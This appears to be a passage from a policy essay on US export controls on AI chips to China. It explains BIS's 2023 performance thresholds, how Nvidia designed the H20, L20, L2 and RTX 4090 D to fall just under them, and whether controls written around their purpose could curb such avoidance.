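- **Renting.** Chinese users could run their work on computers in other countries. BIS shared this concern but was still considering how to respond.

The 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres. A seller can check a customer's name against the list much more easily than it can check how large the customer's computer will become, but the list cannot cover centres that nobody has identified.

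In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted tighter chip controls, wrote that DeepSeek's cluster was likely in breach of the supercomputer restrictions, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The cluster is clearly small enough to fall under the definition, since 2,048 chips in machines of eight make 256 machines, which would fit in 400 racks even with only one machine in each. To reach either computing-power limit, each chip would have to contribute about 49 trillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers or 98 trillion on 32-bit numbers. Whether the chips do so is harder to judge, because an AI chip has more than one peak rate and BIS's definition does not specify which to use. The chip's matrix units handle shortened number formats much faster than its ordinary circuits handle full-length ones.

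Even if the cluster exceeded the limit, a seller would have broken the rule only if it knew what the chips were for. The regulations define knowledge broadly.

### Did Nvidia do anything wrong?

In a statement to Reuters carried by Euronews (2022), Nvidia said that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control". On this reading, the government had decided which chips were too dangerous to sell freely, and Nvidia designed a chip outside that group. A numerical limit lets companies plan, but they would have no reason to trust it if they could get into trouble for staying below it. BIS made a related point in 2023, when a commenter suggested that companies' own compliance programmes reduced the need for more controls. BIS answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

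The less generous reading is that Nvidia defeated the rule's purpose by continuing to supply China with nearly the same chips. Wayne Lam, an analyst quoted by HotHardware, said the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100". Fortune (2023) described Nvidia's response as "a clever tweak" followed by a new label. The H800's users included Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies.

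Nvidia's conduct was legal avoidance, but the A800 and H800 largely preserved the capability the rule was meant to restrict. It is unclear whether BIS considered sales of chips below the rule's limits acceptable. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800. BIS had stopped sales of the A100 with a letter, and it could have sent another about the A800 in November 2022. The A800 stayed on the market for most of the following year, which suggests that officials either tolerated it or had not yet decided what to do. Their attitude later hardened, and in December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies against redesigning chips to get around a limit.

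### A year to repair

BIS announced a replacement on 17 October 2023, saying it had learned from public reporting, comments and intelligence that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" AI training capability. BIS did not name the chips or publish measurements, so it is hard to know how close their capability was. CSET connects the finding to Nvidia's chips for China and notes that BIS removed the link test Nvidia had designed them around.

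The new rule, which replaced the link test with a measure of computing power per area of silicon, took effect on 17 November 2023, about a year after Nvidia confirmed the A800. BIS had taken three months to close the second Huawei gap by deleting one condition. But deleting the link condition from 3A090 would have meant controlling the RTX 4090 like a data-centre chip, so BIS needed another way to tell the two kinds of chip apart. It worked with its technical advisory committees on the new limits.

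The delay gave Chinese companies time to buy chips that passed the link test, about a year for A800s and about seven months for H800s. CSET expected them to rely in the short term partly on stockpiles of chips they had already imported. BIS understood the danger of stockpiling. When commenters asked for longer notice of new rules, it replied that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

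## The October 2023 threshold, and the chips that still fitted under it

By October 2023 Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an article in the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis. The replacement rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the link test that these chips had passed. It instead classified chips by their total computing power, their computing power per square millimetre of silicon, and whether the maker had designed or marketed them for data centres.

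### How to score a chip

The main score is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × *MacTOPS* × *bit length*, added up over all the processing units on the chip

*MacTOPS* is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each one calculates A × B + C, a step that AI models repeat constantly. Data sheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The A100 can do 156 trillion of these computations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its score under the old rule.

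The new definition specifies that BIS counts only a chip's processing rate without sparsity, a feature that lets many AI chips skip some of the zeros in suitably arranged data. Makers often advertise the higher rate that sparsity allows, and counting that rate instead could have doubled a chip's score.

The second score is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

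A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chip package may hold several. The "applicable" area includes only logic dies with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. CSET equates non-planar transistors with manufacturing processes of roughly 16 nanometres and below.

The definition left exporters unsure what to measure, so the Bureau of Industry and Security answered them that December in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). An exporter must count the whole area of a logic die, including any memory built into it. Separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory don't count, nor do small dies with older, flat transistors. If a maker stacks one logic die on another, the area of every level counts.

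### Two tiers

The rewritten entry has two paragraphs. Paragraph a covers a chip with either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph b covers a chip with either

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

A note then exempts chips that are not for data centres and have a TPP under 4,800. The combined result for a shipment to China is as follows. "Notify" means the exporter may use a faster procedure than a licence application, and "free" means 3A090 imposes no requirement.

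| TPP | Density | Data-centre chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Notify |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Free |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify | Free |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Free |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify | Free |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | Free | Free |
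| Under 1,600 | Any | Free | Free |

A density of 5.92 triggers a licence requirement, while 3.2 usually triggers only notification. Summaries of the rule have often simplified this. Patel, Xie and colleagues, for example, call 5.92 "an absolute ban" and 3.2 the line for a licence, and they leave out the line at 1.6. BIS was sometimes unclear too. It told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed parameter in 3A090, but the text it adopted has none. Only the lower entry, 3A991, still has a link test.

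Each part of the test addresses a workaround. Dropping the link test meant that the A800 and H800 now needed a licence. BIS added the density thresholds to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, a maker could split an A100 into three chips with a TPP of 1,664 each and sell them without a licence. Each chip would have the same density as the A100, 6.04, so each needs a licence under the new rule.

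CSET explains that if BIS had simply lowered the TPP limit to 1,600, it would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards. Old chips tend to have low density because their transistors are larger, so they fall below the density limit. Gaming cards can be as dense as data-centre chips, so BIS needed the marketing test to exempt them.

### License Exception NAC

The middle tier, for chips that BIS considered less dangerous but still useful for training AI, relies on a new License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exception covers data-centre chips in paragraph b and other chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An exporter must notify BIS before shipping to China or another arms-embargoed country or, according to the December guidance, to a company headquartered in one.

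The exporter first needs a written purchase order. It then sends BIS a notice with the chip's TPP and density, and documents showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip. The notice also includes the names of the buyer and end user, the quantity, the value and the expected use. BIS and other agencies have 25 calendar days to respond, and the exporter then receives either a confirmation number or an instruction to apply for a licence. The exporter can't use NAC if the buyer or the expected use is military. It needs only one notice for repeated shipments under the same order.

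BIS told one exporter that it could not assume an eligible chip was exempt, as the name suggests, because BIS would also consider the quantity, the buyer and the use. For the same reason, BIS refused to publish a list of eligible chips. An approval covers only the exporter that asked for it. CSET calls the procedure an "expedited license" with an unknown standard of review. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents US chip companies, asked for a formal review process between agencies and a right of appeal.

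NAC lets BIS approve an order for ten chips and stop an order for ten thousand. The thresholds treat both orders the same because they apply to each chip. But when an exporter designs a product or signs a contract, it cannot know whether BIS will approve the sale.

The procedure also fits poorly with the way companies sell gaming cards. BIS allows only one end user per notification and says a distributor may not be a party to it. Gamers mostly buy their cards from shops, which buy from distributors, so it is hard to see how a company could use NAC for ordinary retail sales. A company that wanted to keep selling gaming cards in China therefore had a strong reason to stay below 4,800 and avoid the procedure.

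### "Designed or marketed"

The exemption for gaming cards, in Note 2 to 3A090, applies to chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP under 4,800. BIS said the note was meant to stop the new limits from covering more and more ordinary chips over time, as the computer limits of the 1990s had.

The note exempts Nvidia's RTX 4080 because Nvidia makes it for games, but a data-centre chip with the same scores would be in the strictest tier. Patel, Xie and colleagues thought the card might need a licence. They cited a rate of 320 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,560 and, on a die of about 379 square millimetres, a density of 6.8.

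Note 2 therefore adds a test of the maker's purpose to a technical rule. A buyer who plans to use gaming cards in a data centre does not change the cards' classification under 3A090. The test is easier to apply than an end-use control because makers leave public evidence of their intentions. According to CSET, BIS and companies' lawyers would look for features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and for claims in press releases and data sheets.

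The word "or" makes the note harder to exploit. A maker can't exempt a chip designed for data centres by changing its marketing, and a gaming card loses its exemption if the maker markets it for data centres. But the maker can still use the same die in two products, removing the data-centre features from one, adding a desktop cooler and selling it as a gaming card. The die can do the same calculations in either product, and a determined buyer can refit the gaming card for a server.

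BIS also has limited evidence, because exporters send in marketing documents only when they use NAC. If the maker decides that Note 2 exempts a chip with a TPP under 4,800, it can ship the chip without telling BIS. In the same rule, BIS asked for help defining more precisely which chips are "not designed or marketed" for data centres, so it knew the phrase was loose.

The note also has a fixed ceiling. Gaming cards get faster with each generation, and the best one on sale in October 2023, the RTX 4090, was already above 4,800. If BIS left the number unchanged, cheaper cards would eventually exceed it too.

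### The requests for a simpler rule

Several companies and trade groups had asked BIS to simplify the 2022 rule. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful business. Another wrote that the rules affected tens of millions of components, software items and pieces of technology, each of which would need checking.

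BIS disagreed that only a few experts could follow the rule. It considered publishing a guide for practitioners to the ambiguous performance calculation, but decided to rewrite the text instead. It also defended the complexity itself: "Focused controls can be more complex than the imposition of broad controls". A ban on all chips for China would be a very short rule, but it would also stop trade that BIS wanted to allow.

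On other points, BIS rejected simplification because it feared workarounds. One commenter wanted to exempt any civilian computer that contained just one controlled chip, unless someone had built it that way to avoid a licence. BIS refused because sellers could then export controlled chips by putting them in computers. But it confirmed that the computer control didn't cover routers, switches and single-purpose machines such as DNA sequencers, even if they contained a controlled chip.

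BIS made the rule clearer in one way. The 2022 rule had also covered products "elsewhere" on the control list that matched a controlled chip's performance, so companies had to search the list themselves. The new rule named nine entries and gave each a separate paragraph for such products.

The calculation for the chip entry became easier, but the test went from two limits to three for TPP and three for density, plus a marketing test and a notification procedure. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that complexity had increased and that some subparagraphs appeared to be missing from the published text.

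The threshold was also harder for a factory to apply than for an exporter. A company that sells a finished chip knows its TPP, but a factory making a chip for someone else may not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that performance is hard to judge from a design file, and that contracts could forbid the factory from analysing the file. Another company might later package the die into a more powerful product. A factory can check its own manufacturing process much more easily.

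### Four new products, each just below a line

Nvidia found a way around the rule within weeks. On 24 October 2023, a week after BIS released the text, Patel, Xie and colleagues wrote that the company had "no way to really game these rules". On 9 November, eight days before the rule took effect, three of the same writers reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) that Nvidia already had samples of three new data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Wccftech reported planned launches in December for the H20 and L20 and in January for the L2. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, noted that this was Nvidia's second redesign for China in just over a year.

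At the end of December, Nvidia also launched a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D. The table shows scores for these four products and the chips they replaced. The scores use Nvidia's peak rates without sparsity and, for the H20, L20 and L2, the specifications reported in November 2023.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | For data centres? | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Licence |
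| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Yes | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Yes | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Yes | Free |
| L20 | 1,912 | 608.5 | 3.14 | Yes | Free |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294.5 | 5.24 | Yes | Free |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.69 | No | Notify |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 608.5 | 7.74 | No | Free |

BIS evidently based its strictest limits on the A100, a chip from 2020. The A100 exceeds the TPP limit by 4 percent and the density limit by 2 percent. Dividing the TPP limit of 4,800 by the density limit of 5.92 gives 811 square millimetres, nearly the size of the A100's die.

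Nvidia's new products follow the lines just as closely from below. Each of the four passes a different one:

- The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400. At 2,400, its density would have put it in the notification tier.
- The L20's density is 1.8 percent below 3.2.
- The L2's TPP is 3.5 percent below 1,600, the level at which density starts to matter.
- The RTX 4090 D's TPP is 1.9 percent below 4,800, so Note 2 exempts it.

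None of the four needed a NAC notice, so Nvidia avoided the discretionary tier as well as the licence requirement.

The L20 and the RTX 4090 D use the same die design. Because of the words "designed or marketed" in the rule, a chip with that die could have a TPP of 4,707 without a notice to BIS if it was a gaming card, about two and a half times the 1,912 allowed for a data-centre product.

### What density stops

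The density test made small chips a much worse substitute. With a TPP limit of 4,800 and no density test, a Chinese buyer could match the total computing power of 1,000 A100s with 1,041 chips, each with a TPP of 4,799. Under the full rule, the most powerful single-die data-centre chip that a maker can sell freely has a TPP just below 2,400, so the buyer would need about 2,081. With small, dense chips that have a TPP just below 1,600, the buyer would need more than 3,100.

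Judged by computing power per chip, the 2023 rule was a large improvement. The H800 had all of the H100's computing power, but its replacement, the H20, had 15 percent. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. To match their peak computing power, a buyer would need about 13,700 H20s, with far more space, electricity and wiring.

Density has no effect below a TPP of 1,600. If a maker cuts an A100 into four instead of three, each piece has a TPP of 1,248 and needs no licence. The maker still can't mount the four on one circuit board, but a buyer can link separate boards. The rule did cover Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card with a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6. This surprised Patel, Xie and colleagues, since even supporters of tough controls had not asked for it. Nvidia's L2 uses the same die as the L4 but has a fifth less computing power, which puts it below 1,600, so it needs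 no licence.

A chip's performance density is its computing power divided by its die area, so a maker can lower it by reducing the computing power or increasing the area. BIS counts the whole area of an advanced logic die, including circuits that are not in use. Patel, Xie and colleagues had said that Nvidia could not get round the test by adding blank silicon, but that is true only of cheap silicon with flat transistors, which BIS leaves out of the area. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's but has 15 percent of the computing power, so its density is also 15 percent of the H100's.

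This makes density a less reliable sign of how advanced a chip is. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on 815 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.45. The H20's density of 2.91 makes it look only slightly more advanced, although Nvidia makes it with the same technology as the H100. BIS could have counted only the working parts of a die, but outsiders can't easily measure those, and chipmakers would have argued over what counts as working.

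The method is limited by how much silicon it takes. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of advanced silicon to be free of the controls, and one with a TPP of 4,799 would need about 3,000. The largest dies that factories can print measure about 860 square millimetres, so the second chip would need four very large dies. Nvidia also uses nearly as much silicon for an H20 as for an H100. Even so, it could make the new products from dies it already manufactured, which helps explain how it had samples three weeks after the rule came out.

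A limit on each chip still could not cap the number of chips. To address this, BIS asked for comments on the idea of selling AI chips in closed sets of, for example, up to 256. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to identify the others in their set, and the set could exchange data with anything outside it at no more than 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. A customer could train small or medium-sized models on one set but could not usefully combine many sets to train a very large one. BIS offered to exempt such products from the chip control if someone could show that the limits were hard to defeat.

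### What a computing limit leaves out

BIS dropped the link test, which allowed data-centre chips with low TPP to have links of any speed. Nvidia gave the H20 links of 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Fast links matter most to buyers who need to combine many chips, and the low TPP limit now forced Chinese buyers to combine more of them. An "or" test that included link speed, with a minimum TPP to exempt networking chips, would have covered the H20.

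In October, SemiAnalysis predicted that Nvidia would have to go back to roughly the level of the V100. The forecast was close on TPP, as the H20's is only 18 percent higher than the V100's. But in November SemiAnalysis reported that one of the new chips was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, the work of running a finished language model. The chip was faster because of its memory, which neither TPP nor density measures.

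Chips running a language model must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each new piece of text. Suppose an H100 takes 10 milliseconds to read them and 1 millisecond to do the calculations, and does both at once, so each step takes 10 milliseconds. The H20 would need 6.7 milliseconds for the same calculations, so with equally fast memory it would also take 10 milliseconds per step. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, so it could finish sooner.

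The H20 was much weaker at calculation, which matters more for training and for inference when a chip serves many users at once. Its weakness at training was consistent with the rule, because BIS had chosen the technical thresholds with training in mind. But when BIS explained why the rule was necessary, it also warned about China's "development and deployment" of advanced models, and deploying a model involves running inference.

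## Can a control be written in terms of its purpose?

By December 2023 BIS had written two technical tests for AI chips, and Nvidia had designed products that passed each one. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo responded at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December. If a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" and the chip still let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Martin (2023), *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, also reports her complaint that BIS had a budget of only $200 million.

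Raimondo also suggested a different way of writing controls. Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023) reports that she acknowledged export controls had traditionally set a specification, which let companies design chips just below it. She wanted government engineers to hold a "continuous dialogue" with the companies' engineers and tell them which capability the United States meant to deny China. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* quotes her example of such a request: "no AI special sauce in your chip". A company would then have to keep any chip with that capability from China, whatever its score.

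Both before and after the speech, the government acted much more slowly than "the very next day". BIS took about a year to replace the rule that Nvidia had built the A800 to pass. The H20 needed no licence until BIS wrote to Nvidia about it in April 2025, 16 months after the speech. The department knew about the chip throughout that time. Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia’s AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says* (2023) reports that Raimondo said on 11 December that officials were examining Nvidia's three new products and looked at "every spec of every new chip".

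BIS could evidently issue a rule quickly once it had decided what to control, so the delay came from deciding. Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips* reports that, by Nvidia's account, the Commerce Department brought forward the October 2023 restrictions on three data-centre chips, the A800, H800 and L40S. Staffing may explain some of the delay. Raimondo said that 100 people at BIS worked on semiconductors. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $14.5 billion in one quarter of 2023, about 25% of it from countries under the controls. That share is roughly $3.6 billion, or 18 times BIS's annual budget.

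Officials also had to agree on what they were trying to prevent. Nine days after the speech, Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", because most of the chips would go to commercial uses, as Cyprus Mail's *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (2023) reports. She now wanted to stop only the most powerful chips, which would let China train "frontier" models, the most advanced of their time. Her remarks give different answers for the H20:

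| Capability to deny China | Does the H20 have it? |
|---|---|
| Doing AI | Yes, and it is especially good at running finished language models |
| "AI special sauce" | Unclear, because Raimondo did not define it |
| The "highest processing power", for training frontier models | Doubtful, because it has 15 percent of the H100's computing power, though a buyer can combine many |

An Nvidia engineer who sincerely wanted to respect the government's intentions could not have told from these remarks whether to cancel the H20.

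### Who gives a law its content, and when

Legal scholars would describe Raimondo's proposal as a move from rules to standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, has its content set before people act. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves an official or a judge to work out the content afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because the government has to settle the details in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because the people trying to obey it and the officials applying it have to work out what it means in each case.

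Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. Over *n* uses, the rule is cheaper if

*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*

Rules suit questions that come up often. How often a question about AI chips comes up depends on who is asking. Few companies design such chips, and Nvidia produced only four new ones for China in the last months of 2023, so officials could judge each design against a broad purpose. But exporters, distributors and contract factories have to ask repeatedly whether a chip needs a licence, and it would be wasteful for each of them to investigate whether the chip helps China train advanced models. This suggests that officials should consider the purpose when they judge a design, and then publish the answer as a chip's name or a numerical threshold.

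Avoidance makes rules more expensive, since the government has to keep paying to rewrite them. It also complicates another of Kaplow's points, that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out how it applies to their plans. Nvidia could find this out with simple arithmetic, and its four new chips all stayed within the published limits, but BIS still did not get the result it wanted.

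Kaplow treats a law's complexity as separate from whether its content is set before or after people act. The October 2023 test is a complex rule and "no AI special sauce" is a simple standard, but BIS could also write a simple rule with one number, or a complex standard with ten factors for officials to weigh. The companies that had asked BIS for a simpler rule were not necessarily asking for officials to have more discretion, and might have liked that less than the complex rule.

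### Creative compliance

Tax authorities and accounting regulators have much longer experience of avoidance. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls it "creative compliance", drawing on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia. Precise definitions and thresholds are especially useful to avoiders, who can treat them as "recipes for avoidance". McBarnet and Whelan, in a 1991 article quoted in Picciotto's *Constructing Compliance* (2005), call the approach that produces such definitions "formalism". It favours clear, easily administered rules, read literally, for the sake of consistency and predictability.

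British company accounts show how far this can go. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A *either* owned more than half of B's equity *or* controlled who sat on B's board. Companies got round both conditions at once:

1. A took half of B's shares and A's bank took the other half, so A did not own more than half.
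2. A and the bank each appointed half the directors, so A did not control who sat on the board.
3. A's directors had two votes each and the bank's directors had one, so A won every vote.

A could then use B for risky borrowing and keep the debts out of its own accounts. Well-known companies did this routinely in the 1980s. The legal test joined its two conditions with "or", the stricter form that BIS left out in 2022, but companies still found a structure that met neither condition.

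In 1989 Parliament adopted a broader definition, based on whether A had a "participating interest" in B and actually exercised control over it. Legislators refused to define these words further so that companies would not have new material for avoidance. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures owned equally by two parents and arguing that neither parent actually exercised control. Even a purposive definition has wording that companies can dispute, and McBarnet concludes that changing the law will not be enough while companies and their advisers treat the law as material to work on.

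### How anti-avoidance powers have worked

Some countries have gone further and adopted a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority disregard an arrangement that complies with every specific rule but exists to avoid tax. Australia has legislated one. British courts developed a similar doctrine in the 1980s, starting with the *Ramsay* case. The scheme in that case used loans, a share issue and a series of sales that cancelled one another out and left an artificial loss to set against tax. The judges noted that it was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose.

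Tax planners read these remarks as instructions. In later schemes they added a business purpose, recorded it carefully in the minutes, and spread the steps over a longer period. The Inland Revenue, the British tax authority, also negotiated with the legal and accounting professions over how it would apply the doctrine. It forbade its inspectors to invoke *Ramsay* without central approval, because losing a weak case could damage the doctrine for all the others. In Australia, a government review of business taxation wanted the authorities to clarify their anti-avoidance power without "mapping the minefield", but McBarnet doubts that anyone can do both.

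British accounting regulators were more cautious still. They took nine years and four drafts to adopt a standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form. By 2001 the enforcement panel had used that standard once, against a small company. The panel had also announced that it would reject accounts that complied technically but failed to give "a true and fair view", but it had never done so. Its chairman thought its powers were "draconian". McBarnet writes that regulators hold back because they may lose in court, they may win with reasoning that later helps avoiders, and a company may claim compensation for damage to its reputation.

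This record does not prove that broad powers fail. Companies may avoid some schemes because they are unsure when regulators will use a power, and researchers cannot count those untried schemes through interviews. McBarnet takes this possibility seriously but notes that a power loses its deterrent effect if regulators never use it. Morse (2006), in *The How and Why of the New Public Corporation Tax Shelter Compliance*, examines how large American companies came to comply with rules against tax shelters, and stresses the "particular power of clear government rules". For greyer areas, Morse suggests a more cooperative approach, which is closer to what Raimondo had in mind.

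The comparison with tax is also imperfect because a tax authority can still collect the money if it wins its case years later, but BIS cannot get back chips that are already running in a Chinese data centre. BIS therefore has to apply any test of purpose before the sale.

An artificial chip is also harder to define than an artificial tax scheme. The *Ramsay* transactions achieved nothing except a tax loss, whereas the H20 is a real product that customers use. Asking whether Nvidia would have made the H20 without the export rule would not be enough for BIS to call it artificial. Nvidia almost certainly would not have, but the same would be true of a chip from which the maker had removed everything dangerous, which is what the government wants makers to do. Officials therefore need to ask what a chip can still do, which again requires technical measurements.

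### The powers BIS already has

US export law has several tools that do not depend on a published technical limit. BIS's *Part 764*, which lists violations of the EAR, forbids any action taken "with intent to evade the provisions" of the export laws. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting.

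End-use controls such as the supercomputer control of 2022 can act as a catch-all because they cover items that would not normally need a licence. They come close to the government's real concern, but they regulate what the customer does and do not constrain the chip designer.

An is-informed letter comes closest to Raimondo's promise because it takes effect at once. BIS used such letters to stop exports of the A100 in August 2022 and the H20 in April 2025.

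An exemption in the U.S. Code lets BIS skip public comment on draft rules. It also exempts BIS from the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act that let people challenge agency decisions in court. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, said that a similar exemption in the previous export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". The present exemption does not cover civil penalties, for which BIS must offer a hearing. A company therefore has much better legal protection if BIS accuses it of a past violation than if BIS tells it to stop selling a chip.

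### Could the ban on evasion cover the H20?

The evasion clause in Part 764 could arguably cover the design of chips like Nvidia's H20. Designing a chip is an "action", and Nvidia plainly intended the H20 to stay below the limits. Part 764 also has separate clauses on prohibited exports, attempts and conspiracies, so the evasion clause would add little if it covered only people who had broken some other provision.

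But the opposite view is much stronger. Exports are allowed by default, and the October 2023 rule never required a licence for the H20, so Nvidia did not evade a licence requirement by selling it. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Superior Oil v. Mississippi* (1930), where a company had arranged its gasoline sales to escape a state tax. The Court called the company's wish to evade the law "immaterial", because the meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can". The company still lost because its sales fell on the taxable side.

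A tax case from 1930 cannot settle the meaning of an export regulation, particularly one that makes intent part of the offence. Still, American courts tend to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and violating this regulation carries a prison sentence. Raimondo's threat to control a redesigned chip from the next day also implied that selling one was legal, since a new control would have been unnecessary if the sale were already a violation.

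The clause is more useful against dishonest designs. Suppose a maker slowed a chip's links to get below a limit and secretly gave its customers software to restore the speed. The data sheet would be false, and prosecutors could use the maker's messages to show intent. BIS also alleged deception in one case it did bring, against VTA Telecom, the Californian subsidiary of a state-owned Vietnamese company. VTA paid $1,869,372 in 2021 to settle six violations, including evasion and misrepresentation, according to Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021*.

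### The case for discretion

If officials can block any chip because of what it can do, a designer no longer has a safe number to aim for. A maker that wants to be sure of its sales has to stay well below what officials might block, and the less certain it is of their view, the wider a margin it will leave. Officials can also consider all of a chip's features together. Under such a rule, a reviewer in November 2023 could have looked at the H20's memory and links as well as its computing power, without waiting for BIS to write a formula that combined all three.

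Discretion deters redesigns only if officials use it reliably. Suppose that scaling down an existing chip for China costs a maker $100 million, and that a year of sales would bring in $1 billion of profit before that cost. If officials always take a year to respond, the maker gains $900 million. If they stop the chip before the first sale, the maker loses $100 million. But if they stop four chips in five before the first sale and take a year to stop the fifth, the maker still gains an average of $100 million per chip. These figures are invented, but a company that was able to sell for many months after a public warning has little reason to fear the next one.

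### The case against it

A company can't obey a law without knowing what it forbids. When British courts adopted their new approach to tax avoidance, lawyers and accountants objected that it was uncertain and retrospective and gave officials too much power. This objection is strong if officials punish past sales under a vague standard, but much weaker if they only require a licence for future sales, because the company then learns what the law requires before it can break it. McBarnet also replies that regulators turn to broad powers because companies have abused precise rules.

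Advance warning of a licence requirement does not protect money a company has already spent. Designing a new chip takes years, and a maker might finish one just as officials change their minds. Nvidia made its 2023 products from dies it was already manufacturing, so it could abandon them relatively cheaply. A company designing a genuinely limited chip from scratch for the Chinese market would risk far more. Vague controls might therefore discourage such a project while doing little to stop quick modifications of existing chips.

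Private conversations also favour the companies that officials talk to. Raimondo said that her department spoke to Nvidia regularly and called the company "a good partner". A small competitor may not get the same guidance. If BIS restricted its chip but not a similar one from Nvidia, the competitor would struggle to challenge the decision in court. BIS could reduce this danger by publishing its reasons, but chip designers would study them as closely as tax planners studied *Ramsay*.

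Distributors and contract factories would also have to guess which chips the government wanted to stop, and they might refuse every Chinese order, including harmless ones. Officials who want fewer chips in China might not mind, although Raimondo said that most AI chips would go to commercial uses and that Nvidia should sell them.

A control written in terms of its purpose is also harder to extend to foreign governments and factories. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials planned to visit Taiwan to explain the details of the chip rules to companies there, even though those rules had a published text. An allied government can copy a number into its own law, but it can't easily copy an understanding between American officials and Nvidia's engineers. It may also disagree about the purpose, as CoCom's members often did. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control many foreign-made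 chips without an ally's agreement, but BIS still needs foreign companies to understand what it wants.

Picciotto discusses the regulation scholar John Braithwaite's proposed compromise of combining general principles with specific rules. License Exception NAC already does something like this, but Nvidia avoided its review by keeping the new products outside the technical range that the exception covers. BIS could instead require notice of every new data-centre chip made for China, even those with low scores. A maker would then get an answer before its first sale, and low scores would no longer guarantee approval. But officials would have to decide within weeks, and they left the H20 without a licence requirement for well over a year.

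### Nvidia and its critics

Nvidia responded to Raimondo's speech by saying it was "following the government's clear guidelines" and working on "compliant data center solutions". Raimondo said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told her privately, "Tell us the rules, we'll work with you." Nvidia had similarly defended the A800 by pointing to the government's test.

Raimondo complained, "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line." The guidelines were clear about scores, and by the end of 2023 Nvidia also knew that BIS had rewritten its rule to stop the company's previous redesigns, so it could hardly have thought that officials would welcome more. Still, Picciotto points out that people can sincerely disagree about what a law requires. Nvidia had greatly cut the computing power of its best chip for China, and could reasonably say that the new rule required this.

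The head of Cerebras, which competes with Nvidia and so has its own reasons to criticize it, called Nvidia's redesigns "Un-American", according to Tom's Hardware. Patriotism is an unreliable basis for a control, because a company that gives up legal sales may lose them to a less scrupulous rival. Raimondo told chip executives that national security "matters more than short-term revenue", and said that if they were no longer selling to China in ten years, it would be because China had designed them out. If she is right, holding back would cost companies less in the long run than they fear, but they would also have a reason to sell as much as they legally can before the market closes.

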